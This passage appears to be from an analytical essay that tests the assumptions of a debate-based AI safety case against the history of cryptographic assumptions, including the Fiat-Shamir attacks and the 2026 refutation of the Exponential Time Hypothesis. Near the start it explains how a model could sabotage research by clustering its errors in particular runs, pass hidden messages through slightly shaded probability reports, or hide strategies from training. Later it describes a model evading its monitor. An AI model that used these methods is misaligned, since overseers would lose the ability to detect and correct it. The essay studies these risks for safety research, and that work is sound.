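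They give no numbers for this calculation, and the result depends heavily on whether errors cluster. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 5 percent of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 100 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 100 or more in one run is about one in ten billion. If instead half the runs contain no bad actions and the other half contain exactly 100, the average is still 5 percent, but sabotage succeeds in half the runs. A model that saves its errors for particular runs could produce this pattern, so a low average error rate isn't enough to rule out sabotage.

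A model could also cause harm without making any errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies an older kind of debate in which one debater reports probabilities that need only be accurate within a tolerance. The debater can convey hidden information through the pattern of slight shading in its reports and still win with the correct answer. Each round may carry only a tiny amount of information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An extra check for persistent shading limits this strategy but does not rule out other hidden messages.

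The sketch acknowledges the related danger that a series of true but misleading statements could sabotage research over a long period. Resetting the data centre makes this harder by separating the runs. But copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

### The assumptions and the eight questions

The table checks the six main assumptions against the eight questions, reworded so that "yes" is always the favourable answer. The entries are judgements, and a different reading of the sketch could change some of them.

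| Question | Stability | Provability | Good judges | Exploration guarantee | Reaching equilibrium | Low-stakes setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes sense without mentioning debate? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Can a critic cheaply demonstrate a break? | For a given argument | Where answers are known | Where answers are known | Yes, with a better strategy | Yes, with a better strategy | Partly, with a red team |
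| 3. Specifies numbers and inputs? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| 4. One claim for all cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes | One per training run | One per training run | Yes |
| 5. Leaves open how the model computes? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Survives more optimization or information? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| 7. Clearly weaker than the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if fully general | Yes | Yes |
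| 8. Has a concrete instance? | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Stability does well in this audit because it is a mathematical property of arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it matches fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily changing a yes-or-no function's inputs changes its output. But nobody has named a research field in which all but a few questions in a million have a stable argument.

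Provability is harder to test because it requires that some strategy answer every sub-question correctly, and one model's failure doesn't show that no such strategy exists. Provability also requires that the model can break its knowledge into steps. But according to the sketch, a model may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. An experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising may be knowledge of this kind.

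The judges fail on the sixth question because training rewards the debaters for finding whatever persuades the judges. A critic of the exploration guarantee can fairly easily show that a better strategy earns a higher reward once somebody has found it, but it is hard to find a strategy that a capable model has chosen to avoid.

Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the exploration guarantee and the judges. If either fails, the model can give wrong answers while the developers see good scores. Reaching equilibrium is closely related to the exploration guarantee because both require training to have found the best strategies, which the model's intentions or ordinary limits of training could prevent. Stability and provability mostly determine how many questions the method can answer. The low-stakes setting determines where developers may use it, and Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous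 superhuman systems not to qualify.

### Which views would accept them

If assumptions must be testable and independent of the scheme, stability and the accuracy of judges on questions with known answers are worth studying now. The low-stakes setting would qualify once someone stated how many bad actions sabotage takes. Provability would need a named model and a field of questions. The other two assumptions would fail, because reaching equilibrium is a claim about one company's training run and nobody has yet specified the exploration guarantee.

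People who demand that assumptions hold in the worst case could tolerate failures of stability and provability if these led only to rejected answers. They would not accept judges who are right on average, because the debaters look for the exceptions. They could also easily tell a consistent story in which training stalls or the model hides a strategy. They would accept the low-stakes setting only if the design of the data centre limited the harm from coordinated runs of errors as well as isolated ones.

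People who defend the use of declared idealizations could accept stability, provability, an equilibrium that training only approximates, an idealized judge and a low-stakes setting, provided developers stated these assumptions openly and had red teams attack the real versions. A perfect exploration guarantee is different because nobody can yet tell an AI developer what to use in its place, whereas engineers can replace a random oracle with a hash function.

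Engineers who prefer layered safeguards and repairs would put the most trust in the low-stakes setting, since isolation, resets and repeated checks are familiar tools. They could accept imperfect judges if other safeguards caught some of the mistakes. They would probably care less about stability, provability and equilibrium than about how often the system fails in tests. They might accept several partial checks for exploration hacking instead of a guarantee, but they would then have to show that a model that can evade one check couldn't evade the others in the same way.

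## First disputed question: how much does long survival count?

Cryptographers trust that factoring and similar problems are hard mainly because many people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently. The assumptions in the debate safety case have no such history. Whether this is a serious defect depends on how well long survival has predicted security in cryptography. That became harder to judge in October 2026, when AI systems refuted an assumption that had stood for 27 years.

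### How assumptions have fallen

Many assumptions are refuted soon after publication. One example concerns multilinear maps, which let anyone multiply several hidden numbers and check whether the result is zero, without seeing the numbers. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed the first plausible candidate in 2012, and cryptographers soon used such maps to obfuscate programs. In 2014 Gentry and three colleagues based obfuscation on one fairly simple assumption about these maps. By the end of 2015 attackers had refuted that assumption in every group anyone had proposed for it. Many of the attacks exploited the zero check, which leaked an equation about the secret values each time it succeeded.

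Other assumptions fail because the people who proposed them overlooked something simple. In 1998 Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka used a variant of the knowledge-of-exponent assumption. The attacker receives *g*, *A* = *g*ᵃ, *h* = *g*ˣ and *A*ˣ, but not *a* or *x*, and has to output a number *C* together with *C*ˣ. One obvious way is to choose a number *z* and output *g*ᶻ and *h*ᶻ. Another is to output *A*ᶻ and (*A*ˣ)ᶻ. Hada and Tanaka assumed that anyone who produces such a pair must know a *z* that yields it in one of these two ways.

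In 2004 Mihir Bellare and Adriana Palacio pointed out that an attacker can mix the two methods. It chooses *u* and *v* and outputs

*C* = *g*ᵘ*A*ᵛ and *C*ˣ = *h*ᵘ(*A*ˣ)ᵛ.

Anyone who could extract a suitable *z* from this attacker could combine it with *u* and *v* to calculate *a*, which would solve the discrete logarithm problem. So if discrete logarithms are hard, the assumption is false. It had gone unrefuted for six years, although the refutation takes one line of algebra. Bellare and Palacio replaced it with a version that allows for mixtures.

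Designers can also weaken a hard problem by giving away extra information. An isogeny is a kind of map between two elliptic curves, and cryptographers believe it is hard to find one given only the curves. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo based SIDH on this problem. SIDH was a way of agreeing on a key that was meant to resist quantum computers, and it required each party to publish where its secret isogeny sends certain points. In July 2022 the American standards agency NIST advanced a scheme based on SIDH to the next round of its competition for post-quantum encryption. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this extra information and a theorem from 1997 to break the scheme in about an hour on one processor core.

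A much longer record can also end abruptly, as it did for some versions of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find *x* given *g* and *g*ˣ. Some engineers used this problem in fields of small characteristic, such as fields with 2ⁿ elements, because computers handle these quickly. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found a faster attack for such fields, and nobody fundamentally improved on it for almost thirty years. In 2012 researchers in Japan needed about five months to solve one such problem in a 923-bit field. Antoine Joux and others found far better methods in 2013, and by January 2014 another team had solved one in a 9,234-bit field.

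| Assumption | Proposed | Refuted | Related problem that the attack left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple assumption about multilinear maps | 2014 | 2015 | Similar problems for maps that multiply only two hidden numbers |
| The variant knowledge-of-exponent assumption | 1998 | 2004 | The original knowledge-of-exponent assumption |
| SIDH is secure | 2011 | 2022 | Finding an isogeny from the two curves alone |
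| Discrete logarithms are hard in fields of small characteristic | About 1980 | 2013 | Discrete logarithms modulo a large prime |

In three of these cases, designers had added something to a harder problem to make it faster or more useful, and the attackers exploited the addition. A record of survival applies to the exact problem that people attacked, so years of failed attacks on the general isogeny problem were weak evidence for SIDH.

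A list of failures can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the assumptions that survived. NIST's competition is more informative, since the entrants are known. In 2023, Daniel J. Bernstein counted 48 percent of the 69 first-round schemes as broken, meaning that at least the smallest version of each fell short of the required security. Researchers broke about 30 percent of the schemes in the first year or so, and 25 percent of the rest over roughly the next four years, or about 7 percent a year. So survival did predict further survival, but a scheme that had lasted a year was still far from safe.

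### Program obfuscation on older assumptions

Program obfuscation outlived the assumptions that first supported it. Under the usual definition, an obfuscator is secure if nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that give the same output for every input. After the attacks on multilinear maps, researchers tried to build obfuscators from less powerful maps. By 2017 they needed a map that multiplies only three hidden numbers. Reducing that to two would let them use bilinear maps, which cryptographers had worked with since about 2000. But the reduction seemed to require new and unusually simple random generators, and attackers broke several of the proposed generators.

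Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai solved this problem in 2020 by replacing the tailored assumptions with four that other researchers had already studied for other purposes:

- A version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in groups with a bilinear map.
- Learning with errors is hard.
- Learning parity with noise is hard. This problem also asks for the solution of noisy linear equations, but most of the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
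- Some local generator is secure. It stretches a short random seed into a longer random-looking string, and each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

The third assumption made it possible to use an ordinary local generator with a bilinear map. Such a map can multiply only two hidden numbers together, but computing the generator's output takes products of more than two. Jain, Lin and Sahai therefore used learning parity with noise to publish the seed in disguised form. Most of the computation can then use the disguised seed in the open, and the hidden part needs only products of two numbers. The disguise introduces errors into a few entries of the seed. Each output bit depends on only a few entries, so only a few outputs are wrong, and the corrections are compact enough for the bilinear map to handle.

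In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed that the security proof for obfuscation doesn't need the learning with errors assumption. It still needs the other three assumptions, so the proof no longer holds if any of them fails, and a large quantum computer would break the one about bilinear maps. But people can try to break each assumption without being interested in obfuscation, as Goldwasser and Kalai wanted.

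### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The assumption refuted in October 2026 concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables that can each be true or false. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition, such as "*x* is true or *y* is true or *z* is false", mentions at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307ⁿ)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best algorithm known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that reduces the steps from about 10³⁰ to about 4 × 10¹¹.

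The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that such improvements have a limit. It states that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. If so, researchers might reduce 1.307 further, but they could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1. A stronger version covers *k*-SAT, where each condition may mention up to *k* variables, and holds that as *k* grows, no algorithm can do much better than 2ⁿ steps.

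The evidence for both was that every known method had hit similar limits. In *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2020), Vyas and Williams describe how the limits of three known families of algorithms led people to propose an even stronger hypothesis. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

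Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved both versions ten years later. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the solutions. A Claude model found the algorithm's core on October 16, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output. Both companies' results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. So a fairly simple refutation had existed for 27 years, while experts took their failure to find one as evidence for the hypothesis.

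Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) which results this affects. Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then problem *X* has no fast algorithm". One is about searching a network of *n* people for *k* who all know one another. Checking every group of *k* takes about *n*ᵏ steps, and if the hypothesis is true, no method can do much better. Another theorem is that if the strong hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a list of *n* substantially faster than by comparing all the pairs.

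Each of these theorems is a reduction, which turns a fast algorithm for *X* into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT or *k*-SAT. The reductions are still correct, but since a fast algorithm for *k*-SAT now exists, they no longer give a reason to think that *X* is hard. Fortnow stresses that *X* may still be hard. But someone who believed it was hard because of the theorem now has to rely on direct evidence, such as how many people have looked for a fast algorithm for *X* and failed. Similarly, if a premise of an alignment argument were refuted, the conclusion might still be true, but believing it would require other evidence.

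### False in general, harmless at every real size

OpenAI's algorithm is faster only for enormous puzzles. Apart from less important factors, the logarithm of its running time grows like

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*),

times a constant. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, the fraction after *n* equals 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶ and is still ½ when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, which is about 10⁷⁷ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's actual settings that it just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a puzzle.

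An assumption with numbers in it, such as "no program solves every 3-SAT puzzle with 1,000 variables in under 2¹⁰⁰ steps", would have survived. This supports Naor's request that assumptions state the size of the problem and the attacker's running time. But an algorithm that is useless today may still be a warning, because others can improve it.

The proof for obfuscation shows why the exact strength of an assumption matters. Finding the seed of a local generator is a puzzle of the same type as *k*-SAT, because each output bit puts a condition on a few bits of the seed. The new algorithm therefore finds the seed in fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps for any constant *c* > 0, once *n* is large enough. Jain, Lin and Sahai assumed only that an attacker needs more than 2 to the power *n*ᵈ steps, for some constant *d* that may be far below 1. The new algorithm takes much longer than that, so their assumption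 still stands. If they had assumed the greatest difficulty that seemed plausible at the time, the algorithm would have disproved their assumption, and their theorem would have lost its support too.

### Cryptography under AI attack

AI systems also attacked cryptography directly in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published that July, describes how Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and improved an attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The model spent about 60 hours on HAWK, then a candidate for standardization, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

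In November Anthropic published results about lattice problems, which include learning with errors and underlie several of NIST's new standards. These standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the schemes more efficient. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the results include a quantum attack on some structured problems. The number of operations the attack needs grows far more slowly than experts expected, but at the sizes in use it would still take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG also notes that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis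 has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

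Their statement defends this research on the ground that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Writing the day before, Goldwasser took a similar position. She argued that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries, and not merely on the absence of attacks. She supports careful disclosure, but opposes slowing research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. (She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.)

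Withholding an attack may protect users, but it also makes the public record of survival less reliable. The joint statement doesn't name any affected scheme, so outsiders can't tell which assumptions have become weaker. IBM's designers similarly knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Academic researchers did not publish it until around 1990. Before then, outsiders could not tell whether a cipher had survived that attack or had never been tested against it.

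### Counting effort instead of years

A year of attacks by a few mathematicians is not worth as much as a year of attacks by thousands of AI systems. So it makes more sense to measure survival by the effort that went into the attacks. Suppose that a refutation exists, that people have spent effort *E* looking for it, and that this is equally likely to be any fraction of the total effort required. The chance that the assumption survives a further effort *F* is then

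*E* / (*E* + *F*).

If effort was constant for 27 years, the chance of surviving one more year is 27/28, or about 96 percent. If effort doubled every year, next year's effort will roughly equal that of all the earlier years combined, and the chance is only about 50 percent. If effort grew tenfold every year, the chance is about 10 percent. The rule is crude, since nobody can measure effort this precisely and a true assumption will survive any amount of it. But it shows why a long history is less reassuring when the search is speeding up.

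Survival against a stronger searcher is also better evidence. Suppose we are 80 percent sure that an assumption is true. If a weak searcher would find an existing flaw only 10 percent of the time, its failure raises our confidence to about 82 percent. If a stronger searcher would find the flaw 90 percent of the time, its failure raises our confidence to about 98 percent. CIRG reasons this way about unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use them, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), also hopes that AI attacks will produce real confidence in the problems that survive.

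Long survival counts as evidence only if those who search for attacks report their failures. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each system. Without such reports, nobody can distinguish a scheme that an AI failed to break from one that it never attacked.

A searcher's skill is also hard to measure. Testers can give it schemes whose flaws they already know, but a model may have read about famous breaks, such as that of SIDH, in its training data. Two searchers may also miss the same flaws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the same hypothesis at about the same time, so they may have similar strengths and fail on similar problems. If so, after one model fails to break a scheme, the other's failure adds little evidence that the scheme is secure.

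A reported successful attack needs checking too. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that checking is easy when an attack recovers a key within hours, because anyone can run the code. A claim to have made an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but human experts often have to check that it proves the right statement.

### Assumptions about learned models

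An assumption about a learned model has usually had much less testing than SIDH had by 2022. Anyone with a computer could attack SIDH, while the weights and training records of the leading models are mostly private. Outsiders can prompt such a model, but they can't repeat its training or look for a flaw in its weights. The people who could refute a claim about its training may be as few as one company's safety team.

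The system being tested also changes. Suppose red teams spend six months trying to make the code-review assistant conceal a security hole it has detected, and fail. The company then releases a new version with different weights. The old result counts in favour of the new version only if the two share whatever made the attacks fail, which is a further assumption. If a developer instead makes the claim about a training method, evidence can accumulate across releases, and a failure in any release counts against the method.

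In NIST's competition, new schemes failed most often in their first year. Nobody has measured whether assumptions about AI models follow a similar pattern. If they do, developers rely on each assumption during its riskiest period and replace the model before the evidence improves.

The 3-SAT problem stayed the same while the systems attacking it improved. The assumption that a model can't evade its monitor is different, because a more capable version of the model may be better at evading it. If so, a year of success against weaker versions is a poor guide to the next one. Stronger red-team models can make the tests better, as long as they improve at finding evasions at least as fast as the new model improves at carrying them out.

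A developer can still use survival as evidence if it records which version the attackers tested, what access they had, how much computing power they used and when they stopped. The result should lapse when the model changes or a much stronger searcher becomes available. The developer also needs a fallback. Internet companies can switch to post-quantum cryptography because researchers spent years preparing it before anyone announced the new weaknesses, and CIRG recommends building systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. An AI developer could keep an older, better-tested model ready, or make sure its customers can manage without the new one for a while.

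## Second disputed question: do failures of idealized components stay artificial?

For a quarter of a century after Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi published their counterexample, defenders of the random oracle could say that only contrived schemes failed when a real hash function replaced the oracle. Koblitz and Menezes found this reassuring. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov posted *How to Prove False Statements*, an attack on a proof system that a company was already offering to customers. Debate has a similar but much shorter history. Its first theorems, from 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and by 2020 human debaters had found how debate can fail without it.

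### Replacing random questions with hash values

Cryptocurrencies need proof systems because a blockchain, the shared public record of who has paid whom, is slow. Its operators leave most calculations to outside computers and require a proof that each computer ran the right program correctly. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the basic method with a professor who has set 100 homework problems and wants to mark only ten. The student locks each answer in a box, the professor draws ten numbers at random, and the student opens those boxes. A student with 30 wrong answers would pass about 2 percent of the time, but one who knew the ten numbers in advance would need only ten right answers.

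Thousands of strangers have to check a blockchain proof, and they can't all question the prover. A recording of one conversation wouldn't convince them, since the prover and the questioner might have colluded. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed using a hash function to choose the questions, or challenges. The prover publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its answers without revealing them, and hashes it to determine the challenges. Anyone can repeat the calculation. A cheating prover can change an answer to get different challenges, but can't know in advance what they will be.

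David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that this method is secure with a random oracle. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)*, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes how designers then got into the habit of analysing a conversation with an honest questioner and adding the hash function at the end with hardly any argument.

### A program that computes its own challenge

The attacked system used a protocol called GKR, after its inventors Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. A prover uses GKR to show that a program gives a certain output on an input that may be secret. According to Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, the inventors hinted that combining GKR with Fiat and Shamir's method was a problem, but did not show what could go wrong.

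A small example shows what can. Suppose that a program outputs two numbers, *y*₀ and *y*₁, and that all arithmetic is modulo a 256-bit prime. The verifier doesn't want to rerun the program, so it picks a random number *r* and calculates the mixture

(1 − *r*)*y*₀ + *ry*₁

for the output that the prover claims. The prover then has to show, working back through the program, that the real output has the same mixture. If the real and claimed outputs differ, at most one value of *r* gives them the same mixture, so a false claim survives with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. With a hash function in place of the verifier's random choice, a cheat could try 2⁵⁰ different commitments, but the chance of success would still be only about 2⁻²⁰⁶.

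Now suppose that the attacker writes a program that computes *r* and outputs the two numbers *r* and *r* − 1. The attacker claims that the output is 0 and 0. This is false whatever *r* is, because *r* and *r* − 1 can't both be 0. But the real output has the mixture

(1 − *r*)*r* + *r*(*r* − 1) = 0,

which is also the mixture of 0 and 0. The attacker can answer all the remaining questions truthfully, and the verifier accepts the false claim.

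To compute *r*, the program needs everything that goes into the hash, including a hash of the program itself. The attacker can't write that value into the program, because doing so would change the program's hash, so the attacker supplies it as part of the input. The attacker can then prepare both the program and its input without knowing *r*.

The trick fails against an honest questioner, who picks *r* only after the attacker has fixed the program and its input. It also fails with a random oracle, because no program can contain one, whereas a real hash function is short code that anyone can copy into another program. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, trace the gap in the usual security proof to this difference. The proof fixes the protocol before introducing the oracle, so the program has no access to the oracle.

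Changing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can copy the new function into the program. The attack would fail if the hash function were too complex to compute in any program the system accepts, but designers want hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large programs.

### Which systems the attack reached

The attacker has to control the program, not just its input. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to hide the malicious part inside a program for any task. The altered program gives the same output as the original on every input, so a buyer who only compares outputs will find nothing wrong.

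Experts disagree about how easily an attacker could get such a program accepted. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that people were unlikely to choose one for a real application, since other programs would probably be more efficient. Canetti answered that programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems, and an attacker might slip something in unnoticed. Eylon Yogev thought a thief could easily use the attack to steal money.

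The researchers attacked Expander, a product made by Polyhedra. They warned Polyhedra before publishing, and the company quickly issued a patch based on a change they had suggested. Arnon and Yogev list several other systems built on GKR as threatened, including some that protect blockchains.

Older uses of Fiat and Shamir's method, such as ordinary digital signatures, don't ask anyone to prove what a program does, so the attacker has no program to alter. In *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, Gjøsteen (2025) says that the result doesn't affect these traditional uses and may not break anything in current use, though he admits he could be wrong. He suggests one possible reading is that everything is more or less fine as long as people choose their programs independently of the hash function. His heavily ironic remark that the users in question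 are known for their honesty suggests he doubts they can be relied on to do so. Bruce Schneier is more sceptical of the danger, and in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* he calls the situations "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and expects no practical break.

One common design already rules out this kind of independence. Some blockchains use recursive proofs, in which one proof shows that another was checked correctly. *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* explains that the checking program must contain the hash function because it has to recompute the challenges. Such a proof can't be described in the random oracle model, so nobody can prove it secure there. Recursive proofs may still be secure, but the standard theorem provides no evidence that they are.

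### Repairs, further attacks and ordinary bugs

Arnon and Yogev proposed a repair about a month after the attack. The prover first hashes the commitment to get a puzzle, spends a set number of steps solving it, and then hashes the commitment and the solution together to get the challenge. A verifier can check the solution quickly. But a program that tries to compute its own challenge has to solve the puzzle too, and the designer makes the puzzle take more steps than the program has. The attacker can't supply the solution as a committed input, because changing that input changes the puzzle. (Bitcoin's kind of puzzle would not be safe here. Someone could solve it with a lucky guess, and a puzzle that takes ℓ steps on average would fall to a single guess with probability 1/ℓ.)

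Arnon and Yogev tested this design in a more realistic model, where every party and the program can query the random oracle. The known attacks succeed against the standard method in this model, but they prove that their version resists those attacks. The problem didn't show up in the old model because too few parties had access to the random oracle, not because a random oracle is too crude to reveal it. The new proof covers only protocols with three messages, and Arnon and Yogev leave open whether the new model captures every way to exploit a real hash function. Ron Rothblum likewise said of repairs in general that stopping the current attack doesn't rule out another.

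*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes another attack, on systems that convert a program into a long list of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. If the first challenge depends on the program but not on the equations, an attacker can prepare an acceptable proof and write a program that generates equations to fit it. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Deriving the first challenge from the equations fixes this, and Fenzi proves that the system is then as secure as the underlying one.

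Programmers' mistakes broke more systems than the idealization did. Thaler had said he was more worried about such bugs in the near term. The security firm OtterSec (2026) reported implementation errors in six proof systems, including Expander. OtterSec's rule is that any value which affects the verifier's final check must go into the hash before the challenge is computed. Otherwise a cheating prover can choose that value after seeing the challenge. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes a verifier in real use that computed its last challenge incorrectly. The paper says programmers often introduce such deviations to make their software faster.

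A careful programmer could have avoided these bugs by following the specification, but the attacked GKR system would have been insecure even if implemented exactly as specified.

### How contrived features became ordinary

The 2025 attack uses much the same idea as the altered signature scheme of 1998:

| Feature | Counterexample of 1998 | Attack of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | A signature scheme altered in order to fail | A proof system designed for use |
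| Where the trap is | In the scheme, put there by its designer | In the program to be proved, put there by the attacker |
| Where the hash function's description appears | In the message that the attacker sends for signing | In the code of the program |
| What refers to itself | The hash function receives its own seed as input | The program receives its own hash as input |
| Which hash functions fail | All of them, with one fixed scheme | All that fit in a program, each with its own malicious program |
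| What the attacker gains | The secret key | Acceptance of a false statement |
| Obvious remedy | Leave out the trap | Restrict the programs, or make the challenge harder to compute |

The row about the trap matters most. Nobody would sell a signature scheme that reveals its key when a message passes a strange test. The later attack doesn't require anyone to build in such a trap, because the product it targets is meant to accept programs that other people have written.

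Researchers got from one to the other in several steps. In the early 2000s they built interactive protocols designed to fail under Fiat and Shamir's method. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind" would design a protocol that way. In 2019, according to Arnon and Yogev, James Bartusek and colleagues extended the problem to the standard way of building proofs from hash functions. Products also changed. In 1998 it seemed artificial for a signer to check a proof about any program that a stranger named, but by 2025 companies were selling systems whose main function was to check such proofs.

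So Goldreich was right to doubt that the line between contrived and natural schemes would last, although this attack does not affect ordinary signatures, as his opponents had argued. Critics and defenders of an idealization could both learn more from a counterexample by asking which feature the failure depends on and whether engineers are starting to build systems with that feature. The random oracle failure depended on the ability to handle arbitrary programs. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports a major cryptocurrency, was planning a bounty for attacks on Fiat and Shamir's method when it consulted Ron Rothblum in 2024. He was startled to learn that its cryptographers did not know about the old counterexamples.

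### Debates about icebergs and trains

The idealized component in the first theory of debate was a debater with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in a false argument. On that assumption, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with modest resources could settle questions whose full arguments were far too long for anyone to read. The experiments that followed used human debaters, who can't search arbitrarily long arguments for flaws.

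*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes these experiments. Several colleagues and paid contractors were the debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one.

At first the dishonest debaters won with familiar tricks, so the researchers changed the rules. Some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a saved "copy" of the debater that did not know which part of the argument would be attacked. They also changed the scoring, because a rule that rewards whoever was closer can favour overconfidence. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent, the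 dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. A scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily enough removes that advantage.

No change of rules stopped obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater built a long argument from reasonable-sounding sub-claims without knowing which were false. The honest debater could say only that there was a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano believed such an argument was possible for every physics question they had studied.

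The judge could not reject arguments for being long, because honest ones were long too. Two honest examples already had about 30 sub-claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides' estimates for the final sub-claims differed at most by about 100 percent versus 96 percent. To favour the honest side, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a small point about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

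Obfuscation was partly a surprise and partly deliberate. Irving and others had predicted it in general terms years earlier, the dishonest debaters were trying to win, and the researchers constructed examples of the method once they understood it. But nobody had chosen the questions or the rules to make it possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that it "emerged naturally" and suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. That is a reasonable guess, but *Debate update* doesn't report how often obfuscated arguments won, and people told to defend a wrong answer may behave differently from trained models.

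The experiments also contain a natural counterpart to an artificial example. Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscation with a false claim about the factors of a large number, as in the example of Alice and the ten ranges. They did not expect this case to cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about prime numbers, so failing to find a mistake is weaker evidence in the factoring case. The iceberg argument gives the judge no such clue. Someone who had dismissed the factoring example as contrived would have missed its warning about arguments of this kind.

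Their explanation was that an expert's reasons often don't have the same structure as an argument a layperson can follow. A physicist may see at once that an answer is wrong but be unable to say which of 50 simple steps contains the error. If so, the failure can occur whenever debaters know more than they can explain in small steps, and that gap may be wider for a very capable AI.

Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find some positive signs in this work that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges to answer questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate between models, compared with 60 percent without one. But an honest debater could often settle a question by quoting the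 story. Such a test shows that debate can transmit information to the judge, but it provides little evidence about long arguments with a flaw that neither side can find. Current models also lose accuracy after a couple of rounds, as Irving has said. The absence of obfuscation in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that it will stay rare.

### Adversaria and Basinland

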